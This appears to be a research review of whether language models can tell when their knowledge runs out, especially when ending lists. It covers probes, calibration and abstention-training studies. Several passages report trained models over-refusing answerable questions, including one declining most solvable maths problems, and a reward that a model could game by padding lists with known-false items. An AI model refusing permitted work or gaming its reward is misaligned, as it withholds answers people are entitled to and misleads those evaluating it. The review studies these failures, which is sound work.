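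The models had some ability to find items in the prompt. When asked whether a particular number was in the list, Llama-3-8B was right about 75% of the time with fewer than 1,024 items, where guessing would give 50%. Sileo suggests that proposing a new item is harder because the model has to compare each candidate with every listed item at once. Having to cover every item at once would also make the suppression that Yan and Jia found harder, because a head's attention weights add up to 1. A head that spreads them evenly can give each of three earlier answers a third, but each of 200 only 0.5%.

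Training Llama-3-8B on sets of fewer than 256 numbers improved its performance on similar sets, but not on larger ones or other kinds of items. Sileo suggests this may reflect a fundamental limit in current attention designs, though a single small model trained on 500 examples is weak evidence.

Sileo's lists came from the prompt, so the threshold of 100 may not apply to lists that a model writes itself. In a footnote, Sileo mentions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated many titles when asked for 200 films from 2022. There doesn't seem to be a direct update for newer models, but related tests show that length still causes errors. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), which included lists of 200 to 500 items, all the models copied less accurately as the input grew. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), which asked models for lists of random numbers, limited each request to 35 numbers because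 models skipped numbers or stopped early on longer lists.

Repetitive text is especially hard for models to copy. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models that copied random strings accurately still failed on repeated characters. When given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote too many, sometimes stopped too soon and sometimes returned nothing. The model probably loses its place because the characters are all the same. Missing knowledge can't explain these failures, since the whole answer was in the prompt.

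## Whether a model can tell where its knowledge ends

Researchers have looked for signs that a model's knowledge is running out by asking the model how confident it is, comparing several of its answers to the same question, or training a small classifier on its internal activity. Nearly all of this work uses questions with a single answer, so applying it to lists takes some inference.

### Asking for a confidence

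Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that the probabilities early language models such as T5, BART and GPT-2 gave to their answers were a poor guide to whether the answers were right.

Two years later, researchers at Anthropic got much better results from models with up to 52 billion parameters. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They took the probability the model gave to "True" as its confidence. The largest model's answers were far more likely to be right when its confidence was above 50% than they were overall. The method worked best when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, most of the probabilities were close to 50%.

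A model can misjudge its own answers because it judges them with the same knowledge that produced them. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size could judge a smaller model's answers more easily than a larger model's, and that models tended to rate their own answers as plausible. This matters at the end of a list, where a false item is one the model has just ranked above every alternative.

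Another of their tests is closer to the decision to end a list, which requires judging that none of the remaining candidates is right. They replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above". The models had been good at comparing concrete options, but their accuracy and calibration both fell with this change. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, including when the prompt contained 20 examples.

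In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for signs of uncertainty in the answers of 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA. The models had some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, but humans were considerably better at it.

### Comparing repeated answers

Sampling consistency measures how often a model gives the same answer when its response to a question is randomly sampled several times. If green appears in 19 out of 20 lists of the Olympic ring colours and white in three, white is the more doubtful item. A model can also use this information itself. When Kadavath and colleagues showed models five of their own answers before asking about one of them, the models judged short answers more accurately.

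However, a model can be consistently wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model might use that association to answer correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, or wrongly that he was born there. If the association is strong enough, the model will give the wrong answer every time.

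True answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. If a question has 40 right answers, a model that knows them all may give a different one each time. In the theorem experiment by Li and colleagues, many valid theorems appeared only once or twice in thousands of answers, so a rule that kept only frequent theorems would have discarded them.

Scoring the samples as right or wrong doesn't entirely solve the problem. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the counterexample of asking a model to name a composite number (one with a divisor other than 1 and itself) between 1 and 100. About three quarters of these numbers are composite, so a model picking at random would appear to know the answer 75% of the time. Similarly, a model listing cities in a large country will often guess correctly without knowing when it has run out of cities it knows.

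### Reading internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and predicts something about the model, such as whether its answer will be right. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

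Kadavath and colleagues had a language model answer each question 30 times. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict, from the question alone, how often it would answer correctly. The table shows the AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia only and after training on the first four tasks together.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
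|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but barely to story completion. A signal that works for one kind of question may therefore be close to useless for another. The table includes no test of whether it works for the later items of a list.

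A probe can also succeed by learning which questions are hard for any model, rather than what this particular model knows. To test for this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so part of the signal was specific to the model.

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) used a simple probe to predict what share of questions about a subject a model would answer correctly, based only on the model's activity as it read the subject's name. They gave the model the words "This document describes" followed by a name such as Napoleon, and recorded its activity at the last token of the name, about three quarters of the way through its layers. The test used 3,472 subjects from PopQA, a set of factual questions,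 with about five questions each.

Across six models, the probe's predictions correlated with the models' actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68. The subject's popularity on Wikipedia correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32, so the probe was detecting more than how well known the subject was. Similar probes predicted the share of true claims in biographies, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.77. A model therefore contains a rough estimate of how reliable it will be on a subject before it writes anything.

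The probe responds to what a model has stored, even when the model can't produce it. Gottesman and Geva trained Llama 2 further on text about one subject at a time, which made it worse at answering questions about others. For 85 of those other subjects, its accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while the probe's prediction hardly changed (46% before, 49% after). The model still had the facts, since accuracy returned almost to its original level when the researchers took the activity for the subject's name from a middle layer and bypassed most of the later layers. If a model used this probe to decide when to end a list, it would continue past the last fact it could retrieve.

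### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) altered signals like these to test whether they affect the output. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They worked mainly with the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and asked them about basketball players, films, cities and songs.

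In the middle layers, some features were active almost only for names the model knew, and others almost only for names it didn't. The same features did this for all four kinds of subject. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and another for the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The first was also active for the song title "Yellow Submarine", and the second for the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

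Ferrando and colleagues then asked the smaller model 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects. When they strengthened the feature for unfamiliar names, the model declined to answer nearly every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the feature for familiar names made it decline slightly less often and led it to invent details about a basketball player who doesn't exist. The effects were smaller in the 9-billion-parameter model.

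These features affect recall as well as abstention. Some attention heads carry facts from a subject's name to the place where the answer begins. The feature for unfamiliar names reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for subjects the model had learned well.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found a group of "can't answer" features that appeared to be active by default whenever a user asked the assistant something. Features for familiar subjects turned them off. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologised and said it had no record of him. It named a sport for Batkin anyway when the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, and sometimes sounded unsure about Jordan when they weakened those features.

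This default may explain why GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for most made-up subjects in BeQu, although nobody has traced the mechanism in that model. Once the model has started a list, the default may instead be to continue.

Both sets of experiments needed strong interventions. Ferrando and colleagues added their features at about twice the size of the model's normal activity in those layers. The Anthropic researchers also had to push features far beyond their usual levels, and activating the features for unknown names didn't make the model decline the question about Jordan. The features clearly influence whether a model declines to answer, but they are probably only part of the cause.

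### Facts that are stored but not produced

The experiments on names treat a subject as either known or unknown. A single fact can fall between the two, which makes it harder to say what a signal at the end of a list should detect.

Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded nearly all the facts in their test but couldn't recall many of them directly. Obscure facts accounted for much of the shortfall in recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular. It could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

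Models also had more trouble going from a detail back to the subject of a page than from the subject to the detail. For example, a page about Oasis might mention that the band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models were worse at naming the band from the club than the club from the band. When they could choose from several options, the reverse question was no harder, so they could pick out answers that they couldn't produce. Many list questions run in the harder direction because they start from a property, such as having opened in California, and ask for everything that has it.

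Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for correct answers that smaller models represent internally but don't give. They asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions from PopQA. When a model didn't rank the first token of the right answer highest, they checked whether that token could be decoded from the model's middle layers. The token counted as decodable only if it scored higher than up to eight answers to other questions of the same type.

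Ruscio and Thompson's trained probe could read the right token in 27% to 31% of the failures. But a token competing with eight others will come first about one time in nine by chance, and a control probe trained on random labels found readable answers in 10% to 15% of failures. The trained probe's rate was 14 to 21 percentage points higher than the control's. Two other decoding methods found similar or higher rates, but the methods often disagreed about which answers were readable. All three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. So hidden right answers are fairly common, but researchers can't yet reliably tell which wrong answers conceal one.

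The researchers then raised the support for the right token to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The token became the top choice in 83% to 92% of failures, compared with less than 1% after random changes of the same size. Even then, only 31% to 38% of the full answers were correct. This method can't be used to correct the model, since the researchers had to know the answer to promote it. Failures where the answer could be decoded were no easier to repair than the others, so a decodable answer doesn't mean the model was close to giving it.

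Small changes in the prompt could also determine whether a model recalled a fact. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 questions that it answered correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. Copying late activity from the successful version into the failed one recovered the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying activity from a different question recovered it in at most 12%.

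These results leave several possible boundaries for the same model's knowledge, depending on whether a fact must be stored, recognisable among options, decodable from the middle layers, recallable after thinking, or recallable at once with the exact prompt given. For a list, the last two boundaries matter most, and they move when the user rewords the request or turns thinking on. If a model has listed four of an artist's songs and a fifth is stored but outranked by a false title, a signal that the next title will be false would be correct, but it would be wrong to conclude that no true titles are left in storage.

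### Recognising a subject and knowing how much is left

A model's familiarity with a subject is weak evidence of how many facts it has left. Ferrando and colleagues counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the cases in between. A player would therefore have counted as known even if the model got only the birthplace and date of birth right.

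Gottesman and Geva's probe gives a more graded estimate by predicting what proportion of a model's claims about a subject will be true. For Napoleon, it might predict 55%. The researchers acknowledge that it can't identify which facts are missing. It also can't estimate how many reliable facts a model could supply, so a model that could supply five might get the same score as one that could supply 50.

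In the models in these experiments, the activity at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so the activity at a subject's name is the same after the twentieth item in a list as after the first. It can help determine whether the model starts the list, but it can't determine by itself when the list should end. For that, a later part of the model would have to combine it with a record of the items already given, perhaps through the same attention that suppresses repeats.

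The Anthropic researchers found a small example of how familiarity can mislead a model. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name one paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Some of the features for known subjects were active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined that question too. It had recognised Karpathy's name without being able to recall one of his papers. A model listing ten papers by one researcher could make the same mistake after the third, because the name would still be just as familiar.

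Cheang and colleagues measured how well internal signals detect this kind of error. They put 12,293 factual questions to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, then divided the wrong answers into two groups. For each answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its prediction changed. If the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as relying on an association with the subject.

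One study tested methods for detecting Llama's errors. They had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors that didn't depend on the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors that did. The researchers' explanation is that internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is drawing on stored associations, and a false association looks much like a true one. Training was also less effective on errors that depended on the subject. Models learned to decline 33% of the questions behind those errors, compared with 82% for the other kind.

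Hard-to-detect errors were a minority, even for well-known subjects. In the most popular of three groups of subjects, 52% of Llama's answers were correct, 14% were wrong through an association with the subject, and 34% were wrong without one. The errors made through an association, which are the hard ones to detect, were therefore about 29% of all errors in that group. They may be more common in lists, where a model that has run out of a director's own films is likely to name films closely linked to the director, but Cheang and colleagues tested only single answers.

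One experiment did require models to know how many facts they had. In *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on the diaries of invented people. Each person had written one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. The models then had to recall all of one person's entries in order. An answer counted as correct only if it had exactly the right number of entries and every entry was right.

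The training included questions and full answers for 90% of the people, and the researchers tested the models on some of the others. Small models recalled an apparently random number of entries, either leaving some out or inventing more. Larger models trained on enough examples usually gave the right number. They did just as well with eight entries as with one, which suggests that they hadn't simply learned a typical length.

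These models had no more than about 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so a model doesn't need to be large to tell where its knowledge ends. But their training was unusually helpful because the researchers supplied both the facts the models stored and the example answers, and made every answer end exactly where the stored facts did. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't match the length of answers to what the model knows.

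Prato and colleagues measured only the models' output, so it isn't clear how the models identified the last entry. They might have stored a count for each person, or tried to recall the next numbered entry and found nothing. The second method would be more useful for ordinary lists, which rarely come with a stored total.

### A weak signal or an unused one

None of these studies tested its probes item by item along a list, and their evidence can be interpreted in two ways. A model may have a good signal that its knowledge has run out, but one with too little influence on the stop token. Or the signal may be too weak, or too closely tied to the subject's name, to mark the end of a list.

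Some results suggest that a model can have some information about its coming errors and still answer. Ferrando and colleagues studied questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined, and found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on passages about unknown causes or undisclosed details. When they asked the 2-billion-parameter model directly whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar ones.

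A signal with an AUROC of 0.732 ranks a wrong answer above a right one more than a quarter of the time, so a model that relied on it to end lists would cut off many true items. The results from Cheang and colleagues are weaker still for errors based on a familiar subject, and the lowest are no better than guessing. On present evidence, a weak and local signal better explains false items about well-known subjects. The signal is strong for unfamiliar subjects and already partly controls whether the model answers. The diary experiment suggests that the weakness comes at least partly from training, and not from a limit on what models can represent.

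A direct test would record a model's activity after each item in a list, just before it chooses between the stop token and a line break, and train a probe to predict from that activity whether the next item will be true. Because true items come first, a probe could look accurate by tracking only the position in the list. The test would therefore have to compare lists at the same position and on about equally familiar subjects. If the probe then did no better than chance, the model would have no usable signal for when to stop, or at least none that this kind of probe could detect.

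If the probe succeeded, the next step would be to copy the activity it relies on from the end of one list into the middle of another and measure the stop margin. If the margin didn't change, that would mean the model has the information but doesn't use it to stop. The copied activity should stay at its natural strength, because a feature scaled to twice the normal size of all the surrounding activity could force a stop that it would never cause in ordinary use.

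The diary models would be a good place to start, because the experimenters know exactly how many entries each person wrote. With ordinary topics, they would first have to ask the model for the missing items in several other ways, to separate the facts it lacks from those it failed to retrieve.

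## Training models to decline or stop

Abstention training is meant to make a model act on whatever information it has about the limits of its knowledge. Nearly all of this training concerns single questions. Developers put many questions to a model, find the ones it gets wrong, and use examples or rewards to train it to decline them. They then test it on new questions, because it could have just memorised which of the old ones to refuse.

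### Examples that say "I don't know"

*R-Tuning* (2023) used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written answers, on three small models (OpenLLaMA 3B and two sizes of LLaMA). In the main version, the training examples kept the correct answers and added a statement of certainty or uncertainty. A variant taught the models to refuse outright, and they refused an extremely high share of unanswerable questions.

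*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with a model trained to refuse. To train that model, the researchers had it answer each training question 256 times, and replaced the training answer with "I don't know" if every attempt was wrong. This definition of not knowing is narrow, because a question the model got right even once kept its original answer. The training therefore still taught the model to answer some questions it would almost always get wrong. The labels also describe the model before training, so they go out of date as training changes it.

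*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on an open family of models, describes a different source of labels. Its developers generated factual questions from public texts and assigned "I don't know" to those that public information can't reliably answer. A model then responded to each question four times, with a prompt that allowed it to decline. The developers kept only the fully correct answers and the abstentions.

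### Three outcomes instead of two

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so no written answers are needed for the model to imitate. According to *KARL*, one line of work relied on pairs of responses in which declining ranked above a hallucination. Wei and colleagues instead scored each response directly.

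A right-or-wrong reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". A three-way reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, guessing earns an average of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, under either reward:

| Chance of being right | Guess | Decline, right-or-wrong reward | Decline, three-way reward |
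|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | −1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 80% | +0.6 | −1 | 0 |

The right-or-wrong reward always favours guessing over declining, as right-or-wrong grading does. Under the three-way reward, guessing earns more on average only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

The training method, GRPO, compares several responses to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average. If one response declines and another is wrong, both score −1 under the right-or-wrong reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Under the three-way reward, declining scores higher and becomes more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, declining can fall below the average and become less likely. So the model learns to decline only where its own attempts fail, and nobody has to label the questions in advance.

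Wei and colleagues trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows the averages when the models had no documents to consult.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama, "I don't know" examples | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
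| Llama, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen, "I don't know" examples | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Training on the "I don't know" examples reduced Llama's right answers by over a third and Qwen's by over half. The three-way reward lowered accuracy far less, by about one point for Llama and four for Qwen. The right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy while nearly eliminating abstention. Compared with that reward, the three-way reward led Qwen to give ten fewer right answers and 58 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

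The model trained on the examples also learned to decline questions in other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model trained this way declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% right before the training. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers also lowered its score, to 16.3%, so the refusals don't explain all of the drop. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right.

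Changing the reward for declining should change how sure the model needs to be. With a reward of r, guessing pays when 2p − 1 is above r, so the threshold is (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama on CRAG, this time with documents to consult:

| Reward for declining | Threshold for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
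| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only 1.1 right ones. Raising it again removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good.

### Training the confidence

Another approach has the model answer every question and state how confident it is. Someone can then decide separately how much confidence is enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. If q is the stated confidence, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

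reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 0.99. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence is also p, and that reward is p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

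Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the needed paragraphs. They also tested the model on six other question sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, calibration error |
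|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After training with the right-or-wrong reward, the model's calibration error matched its share of wrong answers, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% elsewhere. A model gets this result if it claims to be 100% sure every time. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. But the error was still large on unfamiliar questions, at 0.21, and the model could be highly confident in several answers that contradicted one another. Such contradictions would be a serious fault in a model deciding whether white is the sixth ring colour.

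### How a penalty can silence a model

The three-way reward penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. Kalai and colleagues propose larger penalties for uses where mistakes do more harm, but training with larger penalties can fail badly. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can end up declining questions it would answer correctly almost every time if it tried.

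A model that declines nearly everything rarely tries an answer, so it gets little evidence that answering would be rewarded. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, which should pull it back. Che and colleagues proved that the common form of this pull weakens along with the reward signal, because both are multiplied by the chance of answering times the chance of declining. That factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. A model collapses into declining nearly everything only if answering every training question would lose points on average and its decisions share parameters, so that pressure to decline hard questions also affects easy ones.

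To test this, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions. In all three runs, the model's median chance of answering on 500 new easy questions fell from 100% to under 1% within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 100%. In the only run with a 7-billion-parameter version, the chance of answering also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

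GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose seven of eight responses to a question decline and one gives a wrong answer. GRPO divides each score's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation, so the wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. The model then learns to answer when it is at least 50% confident, even if its developers wanted a threshold of 90%.

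Che and colleagues recommend training the model to always give an answer and a confidence, as RLCR does, and applying the confidence threshold only when people use the model. They also weight correctness more heavily than RLCR does. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions with confidence above the threshold from 47% to about 80%. They point out that TruthRL used a penalty of 1, which GRPO leaves unchanged, and that its training questions may not have met the conditions for collapse.

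Other methods try to prevent collapse by adjusting the reward. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains agents that search for information, and it lowers the reward for declining as the model's estimated chance of being right rises. It also adds a penalty if the model starts declining too much. *TIAR* (2026) adapts the reward to the difficulty of each question. Che and colleagues' proof concerns fixed rewards, so it doesn't directly rule out these methods. However, UCPO, another method with changing rewards, did poorly in an independent comparison.

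### Correct answers withheld

That comparison also offers the best evidence on whether abstention training makes models withhold what they know. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) first point out that a fair test has to compare models that answer the same share of questions, which researchers usually don't do. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first makes far fewer errors, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% it was surest of.

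Zhang and colleagues trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with each method. For comparison, they used a probe of internal activity to discard the least reliable answers from models with no abstention training until the answer rates matched. The table gives the share of the models' answers that were wrong, averaged over three sets of questions.

| Method | Errors with this method | Errors with the original model and a probe | Errors with an accuracy-trained model and a probe |
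|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than filtering the original model's answers. TruthRL did better than filtering, but mainly because training made the model's answers more accurate. It was no better at choosing which questions to decline than a filter that compared repeated answers. The original model had got about 84% of the questions each method declined wrong.

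The original model had answered the other 16% correctly. TruthRL declined about 44% of questions on average, so it withheld very roughly 7 right answers and avoided 37 wrong ones per 100 questions. Some of the 7 may have been lucky guesses, because Zhang and colleagues counted only one attempt at each question.

Wei and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that their model declines because it recognises the limits of its knowledge. On difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, it declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. This shows that the model avoids many false answers, but not whether it also withholds true ones, since it had hardly any to withhold. The results of Zhang and colleagues answer the objection better, because they suggest that a model trained with a well-designed reward withholds some knowledge, but much less than models trained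 on the early examples did.

The share of questions a trained model answers is also hard to change. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models with the same three rewards for declining that Wei and colleagues used, that share varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine cases, sometimes in the wrong direction. Wei and colleagues had seen an 18-point change, but their models had documents available and answered different questions.

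### Questions that nobody can answer

Declining is also the right response when a question has no definite answer, however much the model knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects over 35,000 such questions from 20 datasets. Some have unknown answers, rest on false premises or depend on personal opinion. Others ask about recent events or leave out needed information. One, for example, asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't state the dog's weight. A request for 25 colours of the Olympic rings would rest on a false premise.

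The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model declined or expressed uncertainty. None of the 20 models tested was consistently best, and larger versions of Llama did hardly better than smaller ones. Recall depended heavily on the kind of question, ranging from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences in recall mean little.

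Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer. They compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, which the reasoning training had targeted. They also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released copies from each stage of training. Imitation and preference training generally improved abstention, but a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable answers reduced it.

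Letting one reasoning model think longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. The models often expressed doubt while thinking but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models show signs of recognising an unsolvable problem but fail to say so. A prompt describing when to decline helped both kinds of model. This suggests that part of the problem lies in what training rewarded, not in what the models could detect.

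The models in that study are now old. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026), a leaderboard page, reports that GPT-5.2 declined 67.9% of unanswerable mathematics problems from the same collection, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each declined 62.3%. On questions with outdated answers, Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* (2026) reports that Claude declined 73.2%, GPT-5.2 35.7% and Gemini 19.6%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with TIAR declined 71.4%, but it was less accurate than all three on the answerable questions. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 53 unanswerable mathematics problems and 56 questions with outdated answers. If so, GPT-5.2 declined only three more mathematics problems than Claude, though the gaps on outdated answers are too large to dismiss.

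*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight newer models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. With the right answer among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never declined, the Gemini models declined about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36–48%, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. When a false option replaced the right answer, these rates rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically clear for just two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. Terra must still have chosen a false option about nine times out of ten. The models therefore differed much more in how often they declined overall than in how they responded when the right answer was missing. The more cautious models may sometimes have been right to decline, since many of the questions are obscure.

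Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, its published account of the model's tests, shows the same trade-off. The model declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 did. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If that score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were wrong slightly more often than right. Mythos 5.1 thus appears to have a lower threshold for answering but to be no better at recognising what it doesn't know.

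For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less hallucination than in Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. On a hard multilingual test, it gave wrong answers to 12.1% of the questions, the lowest share among the models compared.

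### From one question to a list

No one seems to have trained a model to decline individual questions and then checked where it ends its lists. The training may not help a model end lists, because a signal tied to an unfamiliar name can keep it from starting a list but is little help in ending one. In BeQu, GPT-5.4 declined to give facts about most invented subjects but still gave many unsupported facts about real ones.

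*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. It trained Qwen3 8B to give three answers at once. One task was to suggest diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, where several could be correct. The original model averaged 0.41 correct diagnoses per list of three. Calibration training on single answers, using RLCR, raised that average only to 0.49, while training on lists of three raised it to 0.77. But every list had to contain three items, so the experiment didn't test when a model would stop.

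On questions with one right answer and missing information, the three stated confidences tended to add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of the lists contained the right answer. The model divided its confidence among the options it had named and left almost none for the possibility that all of them were wrong, a fault that would matter for stopping.

The reward used for those lists would also be unsuitable if the model could choose their length, because it could increase its reward by adding items it knows are false. The reward is one point for each correct item minus the average squared error of the confidences. If a list has three items, each with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50%, the expected reward is 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25. Adding an item that is certainly false, with a confidence of zero, lowers the average error and raises the expected reward to 1.31.

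When a question has many right answers, agreement between repeated answers is a poor guide and would also make a poor training label. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tested models on 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers grew, the models were right more often but their measured confidence fell, especially in larger models. Labels based on this confidence would teach a model to decline the list questions it most often gets right.

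Most of these schemes handle partial answers poorly. The filter in *K2-Horizon* discards partly correct responses. In a list task, that would include four of the five Olympic ring colours followed by an honest "I can't recall the fifth". Kirichenko and colleagues count some partial answers as abstention, but don't measure whether those answers stop in the right place. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) lets a model abstain at any token, which is closer to ending a list, but the software then switches to a refusal or passes the question on, so the true items already written may be lost.

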